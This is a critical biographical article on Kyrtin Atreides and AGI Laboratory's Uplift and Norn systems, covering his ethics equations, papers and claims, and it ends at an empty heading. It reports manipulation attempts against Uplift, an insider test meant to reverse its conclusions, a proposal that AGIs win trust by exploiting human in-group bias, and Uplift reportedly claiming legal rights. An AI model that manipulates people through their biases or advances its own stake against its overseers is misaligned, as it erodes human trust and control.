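# Kyrtin Atreides: career and role at AGI Laboratory and the Uplift project

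## Who Kyrtin Atreides is and how he joined AGI Laboratory

Kyrtin Atreides is the chief operations officer of AGI Laboratory, a small private research group trying to build human-like artificial intelligence. From mid-2019 to January 2022, the group ran Uplift, an experimental AI system in which software and human contributors worked together. The laboratory has since been rebuilding the system under the brand name Norn. Atreides worked on Uplift, publishes papers and essays, and speaks for the laboratory in interviews. He chose his name as an adult, taking "Kyrtin" from an online alias and choosing "Atreides" to reflect his sense of strategy.

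Most of the public record on Atreides comes from him, his colleague David J. Kelley, or organisations close to them. Uplift had its own website, and Atreides writes a good deal under his own name. These sources are good evidence of what the two men set out to do, but much weaker evidence of what they achieved. Outsiders have taken notice only occasionally. In Mind Matters' *Can Uplift, a “Hive Mind” Chatbot, Solve Your Business Problems?* (2021), which began with a project description that a reader had sent in, Eric Holloway called the idea a classic example of "Soylent AI", after *Soylent Green*, a film in which a manufactured food turns out to contain people.

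AGI Laboratory dates its own beginning to 2016 and describes itself as a group of researchers and engineers who build new kinds of AI. Kelley is its principal scientist. According to his profile on IAmTranshuman, a website where transhumanists introduce themselves, he has written software for 35 years and also works as chief software architect on a product programme at the Boston Consulting Group. (Transhumanists think people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind.)

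The "AGI" in the laboratory's name stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI able to handle the broad range of intellectual tasks that people can. Definitions vary a lot. In November 2025, in The Entropy Podcast episode *Reimagining Intelligence The Future of AGI with Kyrtin Atreides*, Atreides sorted them into low, middle and high bars. He said that Uplift had met many of the criteria for the middle bar. His high bar adds three abilities that Uplift lacked: working in real time, using more or less computing power as needed, and improving its own code.

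The laboratory's design for such a mind is the Independent Core Observer Model (ICOM). An ICOM system stores knowledge as a graph, a web of linked concepts, and attaches emotional values to it, so that something like emotion drives its behavior. Most current AI products run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict and produce language, but these models have only a small part in ICOM. Atreides said on the podcast that in 2019 the team used a small, primitive language model to turn graph data into sentences.

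A mediated artificial superintelligence (mASI) combines ICOM software with human contributors, or mediators, who take part in the system's thinking. Uplift was an mASI, which explains Holloway's film reference. "Superintelligence" here refers to an aim, since no one has demonstrated that ability in Uplift.

### From futurism to machine ethics

The fullest account of how Atreides came to this work is his own short profile on IAmTranshuman, in which he names no degree, employer or year. He writes that he discovered the writings of futurists such as Jacque Fresco, the American designer who founded the Venus Project and wanted to replace money with planned sharing of resources, and that he met futurists and transhumanists in Seattle. He also describes a lifelong focus on ethics, which led him to cognitive biases (systematic errors in human judgement), and a particular interest in effective altruism,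 a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good.

Atreides writes that these interests led him to equations for teaching ethics to AGI systems in a form that a machine can compute. He designed them so that a system's ethical quality would rise directly with its cognitive capacity, eventually beyond what unmodified humans can reach. His comments on The Entropy Podcast years later make the reason fairly clear. A system that keeps learning will change after its makers build it, so good values at the start are not enough. Atreides calls this the hardest version of the alignment problem (getting an AI's aims to agree with human ones).

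In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he posts as Kyrtin, Atreides partly explains what such equations would compute. He defines ethics as what would remain of moral systems if all bias were removed. He thinks beliefs and intentions are among the things that obscure ethics, so he excludes them from the calculation. In his view, an ethical system measures the positive or negative value of actions and responds in proportion. Positive value comes from improving quality of life, multiplied by scale and over time, and negative value matters just as much. A person's total moves back towards neutral only through reward or punishment, not with the passage of time. The system may change how people behave, but that is not its purpose.

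This fits oddly with effective altruism. Effective altruists mostly ask what good an action will do from now on, and many of them would say that a punishment which prevents nothing just adds suffering. Atreides says his ethics "isn't a welfare maximization game". He defends punishment by arguing that a system which treated positive and negative value unequally would be discriminatory and unstable, but that is close to restating his view. Leaving out intentions is also a problem, since an accident and a deliberate attack that do equal damage would then carry the same negative value. Most legal and moral traditions treat that difference as information about the act, not as a bias. The punishments he has in mind can also be extreme. In the same comments, he predicts that several thousand wealthy investors will spend billions of years being punished for their crimes if indefinite life extension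 proves possible.

He is optimistic about AGI itself, partly because of how he defines it. He argues that no useful definition of AGI covers the paperclip maximiser, a well-known AI safety thought experiment about a machine that consumes everything else to make paperclips. He says human-like abilities need a working motivational system and that emotion is the only known example, citing researchers including Antonio Damasio and Lisa Feldman Barrett. This is why ICOM includes emotional values. But the argument does little to settle the safety question, because a capable machine without emotions would be just as dangerous even if it didn't count as AGI. Atreides seems to accept a version of this point. On the podcast, he said that today's language-model agents, which he does not consider intelligent, could reach a "paperclip monster phase" if people connected them to enough other systems.

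He also says on the forum that Uplift showed all the necessary capacities of actual AGI. On the podcast, he said only that it satisfied many of the middle criteria.

Atreides does not explain in the profile, on the forum or on the podcast how he met Kelley. He does mention that they both studied collective intelligence, the ability of a group to reason better than its members do alone. He says that applying it to ethics became the laboratory's answer to the hard version of the alignment problem.

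### The Foundation and the Cognitive Bias Foundation

Atreides's profile also mentions work with a non-profit, The Foundation, without giving a title or duties. Kelley writes in his profile that he helped start the foundation that built the Transhuman House and a transhumanist library, apparently the same organisation. The Foundation, AGI Laboratory and the BICA Society, which promotes biologically inspired designs for AI, ran a virtual summit on collective superintelligence in June 2021, according to a notice published by the Lifeboat Foundation. Kelley had links to all three, since he lists himself as executive director for BICA*AI, the society's conference.

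Atreides says in his profile that he leads the Cognitive Bias Foundation, an open-source project that began in 2019. It aims to build software that automatically flags every form of cognitive bias. The foundation's *License* (2019) lets anyone reuse the material free of charge. It lists twelve contributing authors, beginning with Kelley and Atreides and including Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist known for his work on AI safety.

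The Cognitive Bias Foundation's *Vision* sets out the method:

- Volunteers collect sentences and label them for particular biases.
- Contributors compare sentences that show a bias with sentences that do not, looking for differences in grammar, tone, word choice and so on.
- They combine the patterns they find into detection rules that a person can read and understand.
- One set of rules looks for signs of a bias and another for signs of its absence. The tension between the two gives a measure of how certain the result is.

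Under the project's long-term plan, top contributors would help teach the first AGI and mASI systems to be less biased. Those systems would then combine that skill with a computable ethics that draws on effective altruism. The project's named partners include AGI Laboratory and Uplift, the system that the laboratory was running.

The team had tested a new version of the detector in three rounds by May 3, 2023, according to the Cognitive Bias Foundation. One test used 150 quotations, six from each of 25 people, but the foundation gave no accuracy rate for it. The online version sorted text into four broad categories and 20 subcategories, while a version on a local machine was meant to distinguish all 188 biases in the Cognitive Bias Codex, a 2016 chart.

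Even with one, 150 quotations would be too few to judge the finer version, since that is less than one quotation per bias. A deeper problem is that the project chose to start with single sentences, in which some biases hardly show. Anchoring is the pull that an irrelevant number exerts on a later estimate, and to detect it a researcher normally has to compare estimates from people who saw different numbers. The people who decide the right answers by labeling the sentences also have biases of their own. The foundation planned later rounds that would compare the detector with human judges in several ways, which would show where the two disagree but not which is right.

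Atreides also wrote an essay on cognitive bias for a general business audience. His VentureBeat author page, *Kyrtin Atreides, AGI Laboratory*, lists the essay and includes a short biography, the earliest of these sources to give his title as chief operations officer.

### His titles, and the word "co-founder"

Two of the sources below are undated and are ordered by their content. The IAmTranshuman profile describes Atreides's work with Uplift in the present tense, and the VentureBeat biography describes a 2023 commercial launch as still to come.

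| Date | Title or role | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Contributing author, Cognitive Bias Foundation | Cognitive Bias Foundation |
| Undated, probably 2019 to 2022 | Works with Kelley at "AGI Lab" and with The Foundation; leads the Cognitive Bias Foundation | IAmTranshuman |
| Undated, 2023 at the latest | Chief operations officer and "a leading researcher", AGI Laboratory | VentureBeat |
| May 2023 or later | Project coordinator, Cognitive Bias Foundation | Cognitive Bias Foundation |
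| November 2025 | Chief operations officer, AGI Laboratory | The Entropy Podcast |

Atreides was chief operations officer by 2023 and may have held the post for years before that. Francis Gorman, the podcast's host, said in his introduction that Atreides had guided and coordinated nearly every major aspect of the company's work "for more than six years". Counting back from November 2025 puts his start no later than the autumn of 2019. That fits with the bias project's 2019 licence, which lists Atreides and Kelley together, and with the start of Uplift in mid-2019.

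It fits less well with Atreides twice referring to "my co-founder" later in the same conversation, the second time naming Kelley. If the laboratory began in 2016 and Atreides arrived around 2019, he can hardly have founded it in the ordinary sense. The early publications also suggest that he joined after it began. Transhuman House's *AGI ICOM Research Project* lists work from 2016 and 2017. The ICOM papers on the list are by Kelley and Mark Waser, another AI researcher, and Atreides's name does not appear. The list also includes a November 2016 press release in which the company, then trading as Artificial General Intelligence Inc., announced an AI system with "Complex Emotional Subjective Experience". ICOM therefore already had its emphasis on emotion and a pending patent application well before the first firm date for Atreides's involvement.

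None of this quite rules out an earlier role. People can help start a company without writing its papers, and "more than six years" gives only the latest date he could have arrived. "Co-founder" might also refer to something newer than the 2016 group, such as the Uplift project or the business around Norn, or Atreides may have used the word loosely for a senior partner. He did not say what the two had founded, and AGI Laboratory's own short history names no founders. Most likely, he joined Kelley in or shortly before 2019, when ICOM was already about three years old, and became one of the two people most closely identified with it. By Atreides's own count, Uplift was the seventh generation of the design.

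## Atreides's work on the Uplift project, 2019 to 2022

Atreides worked on Uplift for all or nearly all of its run. Several of his duties involved the stage where people took part in the system's thinking, so they are hard to follow without some idea of how Uplift worked.

### How Uplift produced an answer

An ICOM system starts with a seed, a body of mostly text data that supplies its first knowledge. From there, Uplift handled a message in roughly five steps:

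1. Someone sent a message, and the software related it to the concepts already in its graph. In a graph, a sentence like "the island imports grain" becomes two concepts, the island and grain, with importing as the link between them.
2. The software loaded the relevant graph data into ordinary computer memory and worked on it there. Atreides compares this area to the "global workspace" of the psychologist Bernard Baars, who proposed that the brain's separate processes share information through a common space.
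3. Mediators added knowledge and emotional values. ICOM's emotional values follow the psychologist Robert Plutchik, who built his model from eight basic emotions, including fear, trust and joy.
4. The system settled on a conclusion, which was still graph data.
5. A small language model turned the conclusion into sentences. Atreides said on The Entropy Podcast that the ICOM software kept changing its prompts to the language model until the wording came close enough to the intended meaning.

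Small language models in 2019 could write fluent sentences but soon became incoherent. If a long answer from Uplift was coherent, most of that coherence must have come from the graph, the mediators or both, which came before the language model in the cycle. Atreides did not explain how the software measured closeness of meaning, so it's hard to say how much the language model added on its own.

Atreides said the team built Uplift to run "explicitly in slow motion". The slow pace suited a system whose human contributors needed time to read and think, though it would be a serious drawback in a commercial chatbot.

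Atreides described one pass through this cycle in which he tested whether he could reverse a conclusion Uplift had reached. The team had a tool for auditing the system and for adding information and emotions from groups of people, and he used it to add material meant to push Uplift the other way. He knew how the architecture worked and had access that the public did not. The conclusion did not change, but what he calls an "orphan thought" appeared where he could read it: "I see what you did there."

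Atreides told this story almost four years after Uplift stopped, as an example of the system's resilience. It may be one, but he was describing his own test, and he gave no date, log or copy of the material he put in. The new material may have been too weak to outweigh what was already in the graph. The remark is a stock phrase, so it is poor evidence of what the software had detected. A better test would have repeated the attempt at different strengths and on different conclusions. It would also have included harmless additions, because if those had drawn the same remark, the remark would not have been a sign of detection.

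Mediators were supposed to influence Uplift's thinking, so the system had to accept sincere contributions while resisting hostile ones. Atreides's test could not show that it did both, because a system that ignored everyone would also have passed.

### What Atreides did

Gorman's podcast introduction still gives the broadest description of Atreides's role, covering nearly all of the company's work, including its research on cognitive architecture. Hosts usually base such introductions on what their guests send them, so this one is probably close to Atreides's own description. His IAmTranshuman profile only lists Uplift among the projects he works with and gives him no title on it.

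Internal testing is the duty known in the most detail, because of the story above. The story also suggests that Atreides did some mediation, or at least used the mediators' tools, although he did not call himself a mediator when he told it.

Atreides also worked on ethics while Uplift was running. He said on The Entropy Podcast that the laboratory's answer to the hardest version of the alignment problem took "a couple of years" of working with the live technology. The answer he reached calls for several systems that hold one another to account, each with a seed drawn from a different human culture or philosophy. Because Uplift was a single system, it could not have shown that this arrangement works, though it could have helped the team think of it.

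The team also found that Uplift had picked up many of Kelley's quirks and habits of thought from the large body of his writing they had included in the seed. They joked that Kelley had accidentally made a weak and slightly odder clone of himself. Atreides considers this a useful discovery, since a team could do the same thing on purpose and do it better. But because Kelley's thinking was in the system before any mediator worked with it, it is harder to tell what the software worked out for itself.

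Atreides and others reported publicly on Uplift. Michael Diverde, for example, wrote the April 2021 introduction to the project that Mind Matters quoted.

### Two and a half years without a breach

Atreides said on The Entropy Podcast that Uplift was "deployed in the wild" for two and a half years, essentially the whole time it existed, and that nobody breached it. He said most people who wrote to it were just curious, but some were trolls or "bad actors", and a few tried to break it. He contrasted Uplift with language-model products that tend to flatter their users. If a user gets one of those products to agree with something arbitrary, he said, it becomes more likely to do whatever the user asks next.

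He likes cybersecurity as a proving ground because the questions are simply whether anyone got in and, if so, how. This is a sensible standard, but his own claim doesn't meet it yet, because he did not say how many attempts there were, how skilled the attackers were or what would have counted as a breach. Stealing data from a server is very different from talking a chatbot into saying something its makers would hate, and a system could be good at resisting one and bad at the other.

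The number of attempts matters a lot. If "a few" means five serious, independent attempts, a system that each attempt had a 45% chance of breaking would still have about a 5% chance of withstanding all five (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Five failed attempts would therefore be compatible with quite a weak system. Atreides came close to conceding this when he said that people "have not had that much opportunity to try and break it".

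The mediators may also deserve some of the credit. If they saw a hostile message before Uplift answered, they could have recognised the trick and steered the system away from it. Human review of this kind would be a safeguard, but it would not make the software itself resistant to manipulation, and it would get harder to maintain as the number of messages grew.

AGI Laboratory has kept the documentation on Uplift's website open for review, so outsiders can look there for signs of attempted manipulation. But examples of failed attacks don't show that none succeeded. To rule out a successful attack, an independent auditor would need the server logs and the full message archive, including unpublished messages.

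### The policy report

According to AGI Laboratory, Uplift's final milestone was a 13-page report of policy advice for a small country. The report covered more than half a dozen domains and cited sources. In its closing statement on the project, the laboratory does not name the country or say whether its government requested, received or acted on the report.

The laboratory credits the work to "the system", which in an mASI includes the mediators. How much the software did on its own matters a great deal, because at the start of 2022, ten months before ChatGPT appeared, a coherent 13-page report with sources would have been remarkable from software alone but ordinary from a group of well-read people with some software to help them.

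The report also covers at least seven domains in thirteen pages, an average of less than two pages each. That is enough space to list sensible recommendations but not to analyze costs or trade-offs in much depth.

The laboratory offers a technical summary and supplementary material on several of Uplift's milestones to people who ask through a contact form, but does not say whether these include the report. With a copy of the report, outsiders could check whether its sources exist and support its claims, and policy specialists could compare its advice with what human consultants would have written. To tell which ideas came from the software, they would also need a record of each mediator's contributions and the drafts before and after them.

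### Uplift and the middle bar for AGI

Atreides's view that Uplift met many mid-range criteria for AGI is even harder to check. He said on The Entropy Podcast that proving a system is an AGI ranges from extremely difficult to virtually impossible, which is one reason he would rather demonstrate the technology through cybersecurity.

He did not list the mid-range criteria on the podcast or say which of them Uplift failed, but he did say that Uplift could add to its knowledge over time. This ability is meaningful because the language models of the period stopped learning when their training ended, but on its own it is far from general intelligence, since a database also gains knowledge over time.

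The claim would become testable if Atreides published his criteria, attached a task to each one and let someone else run the tasks. He distrusts benchmarks because developers can always game them. Outsiders could mostly prevent that by writing new tasks and keeping them secret until the test. Even then, the result would apply to Uplift and its mediators together unless the testers removed the mediators.

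### Holloway's "Soylent AI" objection

Eric Holloway centred his criticism on this problem in a May 2021 article in Mind Matters, saying that it was very hard to work out what Uplift was. He noticed a lot of talk about knowledge graphs and a large amount of human involvement, and concluded that the AI was "really made out of people". He argued that a person who reviewed the prompts could guide the software along the right path through its graph, and might even adjust the reply, so it was no surprise that Uplift gave more coherent answers than a purely automated system.

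He also argued that supporters of the project who believe people are algorithms will see no sharp distinction between the mediators and the machine, and so can call the whole system an AGI.

Mind Matters raises money for the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, and its appeal to readers refers to "the enduring truth of human exceptionalism", the view that people are different in kind from animals and machines. A writer there is likely to be sceptical of any claim to have built a human-like mind. But Holloway's main objection doesn't depend on that view, because someone who expected machines to become as intelligent as people could still ask how much of Uplift's intelligence came from its mediators.

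He had little evidence, however. He was responding to the project's descriptions of itself, and he suggested that people might be reviewing prompts or adjusting replies but did not show that they did either. The second argument is weaker because it concerns what the project's supporters believe about human nature, which does not affect Uplift's performance.

The laboratory never hid the human participation. It put "mediated" in the name of the design, and the project presented Uplift as a form of collective intelligence. Atreides's later comments on The Entropy Podcast suggest how he might answer Holloway. He said that people get much of their intelligence from feedback, and that in a room full of others they learn from body language and tone of voice. On this view, a system that learns from the people around it does what human minds do all the time.

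This is a fair defence of the design, but it leaves Holloway's question open, because a system can learn from many people and still be tested without their help. According to Holloway, the introduction by Diverde, the project's blogger, said that Uplift believed it deserved legal rights. A reader could not tell whether that idea came from Kelley's writing in the seed, from a mediator, or from connections the software made itself, and the source matters when the claim is about legal rights.

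### A test that would settle it

An experimenter could separate the contributions by giving four arrangements the same questions, time and sources. Judges would then score the answers without knowing which arrangement produced them.

| Who or what answers | What the scores would show |
|---|---|
| Uplift with its mediators | How well the full system performs |
| Uplift without mediators | What the software can do alone |
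| Similar people without Uplift | What the mediators could do alone |
| Similar people with a simple program that pools their views | Whether ICOM adds anything beyond organising a group |

Suppose the full system scored 80, the people alone scored 70 and the people with the simple program scored 79. Nine of the ten points Uplift appeared to add would then come from pooling the people's views, which a much simpler program could do. If Uplift alone scored 75, Holloway's objection would be much weaker. The experimenter would also want to repeat the software-only test with a seed that left out Kelley's writing, to see how much of the score depended on it.

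Kelley did part of this. The project's use case, as quoted in Mind Matters, cites preliminary studies in which a group of average people using a system like the mASI outperformed highly intelligent people who had trained together as a team. This is some evidence against the strongest version of Holloway's objection, because if abler people did worse without the system, the system was probably adding something. But the comparison can't show whether the benefit came from ICOM or from a good way of combining opinions, and it doesn't show what the software could do alone.

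The mASI researchers also planned an e-governance study that would put a fixed set of questions to different groups using different methods. It was meant to find the best way to apply the technology to government, not to measure how much of the thinking the software did. Neither Atreides on the podcast nor AGI Laboratory in its closing statement reports a test of Uplift without its mediators.

Atreides's attempt to reverse Uplift's conclusion is more relevant to this than he seems to have noticed. If Uplift really did keep its conclusion under deliberate pressure from a person inside the system, its mediators did not fully control it. A recorded series of such tests would have been a good reply to Holloway.

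### The shutdown in January 2022

Uplift stopped in January 2022, after the policy report. AGI Laboratory presents this as a planned move to a new phase. The team wanted Norn, the rebuilt system, to work in real time and use computing power flexibly, two of the high-bar abilities that Uplift lacked. The team also had nearly three years' worth of planned improvements to add.

On The Entropy Podcast, Atreides was blunter about the old system's limits. Uplift ran on a framework with "a whole ton of engineering debt", meaning shortcuts that save time at first but take more work to fix later. He still thinks the shortcuts were the right choice, because they let the team start its research a couple of years sooner and learn from it what the proper infrastructure would need. The resulting system was good for research but unsuitable for commercial use.

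The explanation is plausible, and the two accounts agree, but the shutdown made the project harder to assess. Since January 2022, outsiders have no longer been able to send Uplift difficult messages and study its replies, and have had to rely on the records that the laboratory chose to keep and share.

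## Papers, blogs and forum posts

Atreides started publishing papers while Uplift was running, first with Kelley and later also alone. He has written for philosophers, researchers who build brain-inspired AI, business readers and effective altruists, but he says he writes most of his text for a machine.

### The papers

AGI Laboratory directs readers to ResearchGate, ORCID and Google Scholar for the peer-reviewed work of both men. *The Human Governance Problem* (Atreides, 2023) is the most recent of the five papers below, and its reference list includes the other four.

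| Year | Paper | Authors | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AGI Protocol for the Ethical Treatment of Artificial General Intelligence Systems | Kelley and Atreides | Procedia Computer Science |
| 2020 | Methodologies and Milestones for the Development of an Ethical Seed | Atreides, Kelley and "Masi, U." | Springer volume from the Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures meeting |
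| 2021 | E-governance with Ethical Living Democracy | Atreides | Procedia Computer Science |
| 2022 | Philosophy 2.0 | Atreides | Filozofia i Nauka, special issue |
| 2023 | The Human Governance Problem | Atreides | Filozofia i Nauka |

"Masi, U." is almost certainly Uplift, with "mASI" turned into a surname. Few researchers in 2020 would have listed an AI system as an author. This byline is also hard to interpret, because an mASI includes its mediators and the name may therefore cover both the software and an unknown number of people. The venue was friendly, given Kelley's role in the BICA Society's conference.

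Filozofia i Nauka ("Philosophy and Science") is a Polish Academy of Sciences journal that uses blind peer review. According to its editorial, *O X tomie czasopisma Filozofia i Nauka* (2022), the special issue on philosophy and computing came out in May 2022, four months after Uplift stopped.

In his contribution to that issue, *Philosophy 2.0* (2022), Atreides proposes using mASI systems to speed up progress in philosophy. The systems would reduce bias, draw on current human knowledge and help supporters of rival philosophies understand one another. He also wants to build individual philosophies into the seeds of separate machines, which he thinks could reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster).

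Removing bias may help philosophy less than he hopes. Some philosophers think it is right to lie to save a life and others think lying is always wrong, and neither side is making the kind of error psychologists catalogue. A system that classed one of these views as a bias would be taking a side. Giving each philosophy its own machine avoids that but doesn't resolve the disagreement.

### Why Atreides thinks government has outgrown people

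*The Human Governance Problem* starts from the premise that people can hold only so much in mind, and that this limit, which Atreides calls their cognitive bandwidth, hardly changes. He suggests that a ten-page research paper is enough to make many readers start simplifying. Yet government keeps getting more complicated. The US tariff schedule he consulted in 2022 ran to 4,334 pages, and single bills in Congress often approach or exceed 1,000.

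When a problem exceeds their bandwidth, he argues, people fall back on cognitive biases or hand the problem to automated systems. He rejects the usual remedies:

- Consultants are people with the same limits, and they may care mainly about money.
- New procedures against bias make the system more complicated, and complexity is one of the main things that push people towards bias.
- Ordinary AI, which he calls tool AI, works from probability, without understanding.

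He thinks some tool AI also makes people worse at governing themselves. News feeds and search engines funded by advertising earn more when their users are predictable, emotional and polarised. Atreides calls these systems the real paperclip maximisers, and their users the paperclips. Because such systems influence which opinions become popular, he concludes that an AGI should not serve popular opinion or the influencers who promote it.

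His remedy is AGI that advises governments without making their decisions. It could use as much computing power as a problem needed, study a whole system of law at once, find the loopholes and check its own data for bias. Each government's system would start from a seed that reflected the local culture, and the systems would share knowledge directly through their graphs. He wants governments to adopt the technology in waves, starting, for example, with a group of 20 countries.

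Atreides suggests that a country which tries bold policies could sell what it learns to other countries with AGI, while keeping the underlying data private to protect its citizens. He also imagines a system with several cores, each representing the values of one political party's voters and weighted by the latest vote. A party with 12% of the vote would have 12% of the weight in the system's advice, instead of losing all influence to a majority.

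He considers growing brain cells in a dish and linking human brains through implants as other ways to get more bandwidth, but dismisses both as more remote and less compatible with human society. Implants, for example, could set connected people against everyone else.

### From complexity to a bigger mind

The argument is weakest where it moves from the problem to the remedy. It may well be true that nobody can fully understand a modern government, but it doesn't follow that something must be able to.

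Atreides quotes the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote in 1945 that the facts needed to plan an economy are never given to a single mind. Hayek concluded that people with local knowledge should make the decisions, with prices coordinating them. Atreides instead argues for building a better mind, and blames the poor health of many governments largely on the lack of a "central system" that can handle all their information.

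He has a partial answer, because he wants many systems with local seeds rather than one world planner. But much of the knowledge Hayek meant is unwritten and soon out of date. For example, a shopkeeper knows which customers will pay late, but that knowledge won't be in a graph until someone enters it, however much computing power is available.

Page counts are also a poor measure of complexity. A bicycle importer looks up the tariff on bicycles and ignores the rest of the 4,334 pages. People handle much complexity by dividing it up like this, so nobody needs to understand a whole telephone network to make a call. Atreides replies that gaps open up between specialists and much is lost when they communicate. This is his best point, but to show that only AGI can close the gaps, he would need cases where better coordination between people had failed because of limited understanding.

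His main example is not such a case. Under a 1922 agreement, the states of the US South-West allocate 15 million acre-feet of water a year from the Colorado River, and Atreides notes that the average flow is significantly less. (An acre-foot would cover an acre of land to a depth of one foot.) The excess is obvious, but nobody wants to give up water, and a perfectly informed adviser would meet the same refusal. Atreides also lists more than 20 years of drought among the results of the over-allocation, but promising too much water only makes a drought's effects worse and does not cause the drought.

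His definition of bias creates another problem. It covers any systematic departure from strictly rational behaviour, "including strong preferences", but governments need strong preferences because a policy must have a goal. A country might accept slower growth to preserve its villages, and an adviser that tried to remove this preference as a bias would change the country's goals rather than improve its reasoning. The cores that represent political parties might protect such preferences, but Atreides does not explain how the system would distinguish a value it should represent from a bias it should correct.

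The article also gives AGI more power than the word "advice" suggests. Atreides writes that it is "absolutely critical" for governments to seek and adopt AGI's advice, which leaves them little room to refuse it. He predicts that dictators who object to their neighbours' AGI could not take hostile action against those neighbours, partly because existing cybersecurity was not designed to cope with AGI. He adds that one or two might try and serve "as examples to the rest". A government that accepted the advice would also want to know who controlled the systems' other capabilities.

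He argues that if an AGI went bad, a large group of others would overpower it, and that it could not realistically deceive them because the systems can share knowledge without loss. But false information can also be shared without loss. To detect it, the other systems would need access to everything in the suspect's graph, including whatever it tried to hide. The first country to adopt AGI would have no such group to protect it.

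Atreides also wants the systems to win public trust by enjoying the local culture, so that people see them as part of their own group. He admits that this exploits an existing bias and calls it an interim step. This is odd, because the same article condemns other companies for steering people through their biases.

### Evidence, and a prediction

Atreides mentions that his laboratory is preparing systems of the kind he recommends, which gives him an interest in the conclusion but also some relevant experience. According to AGI Laboratory, Uplift had written its 13-page policy report by January 2022, and Atreides was still consulting sources for the article that July. The report would have been the obvious evidence, but he does not mention it or compare any advice from an ICOM system with advice from people.

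Atreides defines an AGI as a system that independently does a wide variety of tasks at least as well as the average person, and that has consciousness, emotional experience and free will to the extent that people do. For systems that meet this definition, he refers readers to "related works" by himself, Kelley and others from 2015 to 2022, but doesn't say which ones. Uplift worked with mediators, so it is doubtful that it met the requirement to do tasks independently.

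Atreides's definition of AGI depends on consciousness, but on The Entropy Podcast he called it "the C word" and said he did not want to get into discussions that involved it. He recalls watching half a dozen philosophers spend more than three hours trying to define it at a virtual conference, while a researcher who had forgotten to turn off her camera drank wine from the bottle. He thought she had contributed more than most of the speakers.

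The article contains one testable prediction. Atreides wrote that either many of the companies behind ad-funded AI would probably go bankrupt within a few years or humanity would go extinct. He named Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, as firms that get 80–98% of their revenue from such systems. By December 2026, both companies were still in business and neither outcome had occurred, though "a few years" is vague and the period he meant may not have ended.

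Tool AI has also improved faster than Atreides's argument allowed for. Language models can now search thousands of pages of law for contradictions, whether or not they understand the text in his sense. Judgement is still needed, but this progress weakens his claim that governments must choose between AGI and collapse.

### Attention from other researchers

Boltuc (2022), in *Philosophy and Computing Conference at IS4SI 2021*, listed the Uplift team's efforts among the "fascinating ideas" in the philosophy of AI, along with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's view that robots should use a form of logic that tolerates contradictions. This shows that at least one academic philosopher took the project seriously, though the interest came from a fairly small circle, as Boltuc also had an article in the special issue that carried *Philosophy 2.0*. The organisers of a research conference on AGI also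 gave Atreides a place on their day for general audiences, alongside Goertzel.

A reviewer's approval does not show that the software behaves as its makers say, because a reviewer can judge whether an argument is clear and worth printing without knowing that. In the 2023 article, Atreides cites no study of the laboratory's systems by an outside group. All the works he cites about them are by himself, Kelley or the ethical seed paper's three authors, one of whom was apparently Uplift.

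### Measuring behaviour on the Effective Altruism Forum

Atreides has gained little recognition on the forum, though it ought to suit his interest in effective altruism. Under the name Kyrtin, he has one post, three comments and a karma score (the running total of readers' votes) of zero.

In one comment, Atreides wrote that the purpose of his ethical system is to measure behaviour, not to optimise it. He was apparently answering a reader who thought the system was meant to change people's future behaviour. He argued that a system that cannot measure the ethical value of actions cannot react to them appropriately, and that one that can measure it but does not react appropriately is not ethical. He added that this idea runs through several of his papers since 2020.

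An AI whose goal was to raise everyone's ethical score might manipulate or threaten people to do it, which is a good reason to prefer one that only measures the score. But Atreides wants his system to reward and punish as well. People who know that a score has consequences will change their behaviour to suit it, so whoever designs the score shapes behaviour, whatever the system's purpose.

Harm is also harder to measure than it sounds. Atreides multiplies changes in quality of life by their scale and duration. Suppose a polluter lowers the quality of life of 1,000 people by 0.2, where 1 is the maximum and 0 the minimum, for half a year, and a reckless driver lowers one person's by 0.5 for 40 years. By this method, the polluter has done 100 units of harm (0.2 × 1,000 × 0.5) and the driver 20 (0.5 × 1 × 40), so the polluter's punishment should be five times as heavy. But somebody had to choose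 the 0.2 and the 0.5, and decide that a small harm to many people can outweigh a ruined life.

He underestimates this problem in the 2023 article as well. He writes that words convey a perspective while equations convey only the necessary information, and suggests that an equation could define sexism as any action that incentivises or benefits one gender over another. By that definition, paying for cervical cancer screening is sexist. The equation would calculate this without error, but the result would still reflect a perspective, because the definition contains one.

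Atreides also told the forum that collective intelligence "always wins" against a standalone system, however powerful. That claim is too strong, because any number of chess players could consult one another and still lose to a single good chess program. He might answer that chess is a narrow task, but then he would need evidence from broader ones, such as policy advice.

### Posts written for a machine

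Shortly before appearing on The Entropy Podcast in November 2025, Atreides wrote in an online post that most of his writing is not intended for humans. When Gorman asked what he meant, Atreides said that his numbered posts had reached about 430, most of them a full page long, and that he wanted to use them as seed text for an eighth-generation ICOM system. He had already compiled some of them for that purpose.

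The idea came from Uplift's accidental resemblance to Kelley, whose writing was used in its seed. Atreides concluded that a person who wrote with this in mind could produce a closer likeness.

He therefore writes his posts to suit a graph. A typical post takes a concept or current event, links it to research studies and works out the implications, including how someone might test the idea or use it to improve results. Each link can become a connection in the graph, so the system would get both the facts and examples of how he relates them. Human readers often find the posts interesting too, because he chooses topics that help to explain people and human systems.

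Atreides expects the result to be the "world's best assistant", a weak digital proxy of himself that can scale its intelligence and improve itself. At one 400-word page each, 430 posts come to about 172,000 words, roughly the length of two books. That is plenty for a system to learn his style and favourite subjects, but it may not learn how he makes decisions, since finished posts leave out most of the ideas he considered and dropped.

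The evidence from Kelley is suggestive at best. His colleagues thought the system resembled him, but they could have known that his writing was in the seed. Atreides could test his own proxy more strictly by leaving 30 posts out of the seed, giving the system the studies and events they were based on, and asking regular readers to tell its versions from his. If they were right only about half the time, the imitation would be very good. He could then give the other 400 posts to an ordinary language model and repeat the test, to see whether ICOM had added anything.

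A convincing copy would bring another difficulty, because the assistant Atreides is now writing for would learn mostly from one man. Atreides himself adapts the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's line that morality binds and blinds to say the same of perspective. He argues in the 2023 article that even the most intelligent AGI benefits from other points of view. For the seed of the laboratory's first demonstration system, he chose writers, comedians, poets and philosophers in sets of four.

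## Work since 2022: the Norn project and public statements

AGI Laboratory began building Norn, the eighth generation of ICOM, after Uplift stopped in January 2022. Atreides is writing his posts for Norn. The project's website has used a tagline about being 20 years ahead. On The Entropy Podcast, Atreides called the tagline a joke about people who say AGI is 20 years away.

### What Norn is supposed to add

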